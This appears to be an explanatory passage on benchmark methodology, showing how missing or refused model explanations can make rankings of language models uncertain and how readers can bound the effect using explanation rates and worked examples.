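The simplest test of a ranking is to recompute it under the drop, pass and fail rules. Model B leads under the first two and Model A under the third, so their ranking depends on the rule. A ranking can pass this test and still be uncertain. Suppose two models each explain 95 of 100 items, and the explanations support the answer on 90 items for the first model and 88 for the second. The first model leads under all three rules, but the bounds are 90% to 95% and 88% to 93%, which overlap. This is because the bounds allow for one model's missing explanations to be much worse than the other's, while each rule treats both models' missing explanations alike.

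*GYROval* includes a more extensive test of this kind. In each scenario, a model chooses between two legitimate actions, and its score is the share of choices that favor one value over another, such as secular over sacred. Didenko and colleagues ranked 20 models and measured how similar the rankings stayed when the model's role or the scenario's theme changed. Their statistic, Kendall's W, is 1 if the rankings are identical. They recomputed six of these results in eight ways each. The variants differed in whether they kept a duplicate scenario, how they averaged the scores, and whether they excluded scenarios with fewer than five usable runs. No result changed by more than 0.025.

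In a separate check, the researchers replaced refusals and unreadable outputs with the most common choice for the same scenario, and W changed by at most 0.0051. This offers limited reassurance because only 1.8% of the English outputs were missing, so replacing them could hardly have changed the overall result. The check also seems to have left out the worst cases, the 38 in which a model had no usable run of a scenario and therefore no common choice to copy. Those cases account for 1,140 of the 2,658 missing outputs, and the remaining 1,518 are exactly the number the researchers report replacing.

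Three of the models had no usable runs for 11 scenarios each, so the missingness bounds on their overall scores are about 5 points wide. The 20 models' scores span about 29 points, or 1.5 points between neighbors on average, so 5 points could move a model several places. The test supports Didenko and colleagues' main claim, that the broad ordering is stable, but it doesn't settle the order of models with similar scores.

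Sometimes even the broad ordering of models changes. When Berriche and colleagues standardized the prompts, settings and scoring of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark.

### Reading a report that omits the counts

A reader can often recover the denominator of a published consistency score, most directly by adding up the counts in the results tables and comparing the total with the size of the test. If the raw outputs are public, the reader can count the explanations that aren't blank. In one *ReactionBench* task, Gemini has 200 records, but the judging program skipped the nine with an empty rationale, so Gemini's average covers 191.

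You can sometimes also tell from the percentage itself that items were left out. On a test of 200 items with one run each, every possible score is a multiple of 0.5%, so an evaluator who reports 93.3% must have left some out. A score that is a multiple of 0.5% doesn't prove that every item was counted, because 95.0% could be 190 out of 200 or 38 out of 40.

Documentation alone is often not enough to reproduce a benchmark. Berriche and colleagues needed 72 settings to reproduce the eight benchmarks and could not determine 44 of them from the documentation.

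Once the reader knows the explanation rate r and the conditional consistency s, the missingness bounds run from s × r to s × r + (1 − r). If r is unknown, the reader can work out how many missing explanations would be enough to put a ranking in doubt. Suppose one model leads another by d on conditional consistency, and both leave out the same share of explanations. Their bounds overlap when that share is larger than

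d / (1 + d)

This is 0.05 / 1.05, or 4.8%, for a lead of 5 points, and 16.7% for a lead of 20 points. Many models leave out more than 5% of their explanations, so a small lead is weak evidence if the report doesn't count missing explanations.

If the bounds overlap, the reader should withhold the ranking unless there is separate evidence about the missing explanations. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of ideological mimicry in language models, applies a similar standard to the direction of an effect. For four models, including GPT-6 Luna, the effect stays positive even if every missing response is counted against it. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the worst-case range is −0.045 to 1.146, so the paper states that the sign can't be guaranteed. Nearly all of that range is positive, so a positive effect may still be the best guess.

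The other results are still useful without a ranking. Although the bounds for Models A and B overlap, someone who wants an answer with supporting reasons will get one far more often from Model A.
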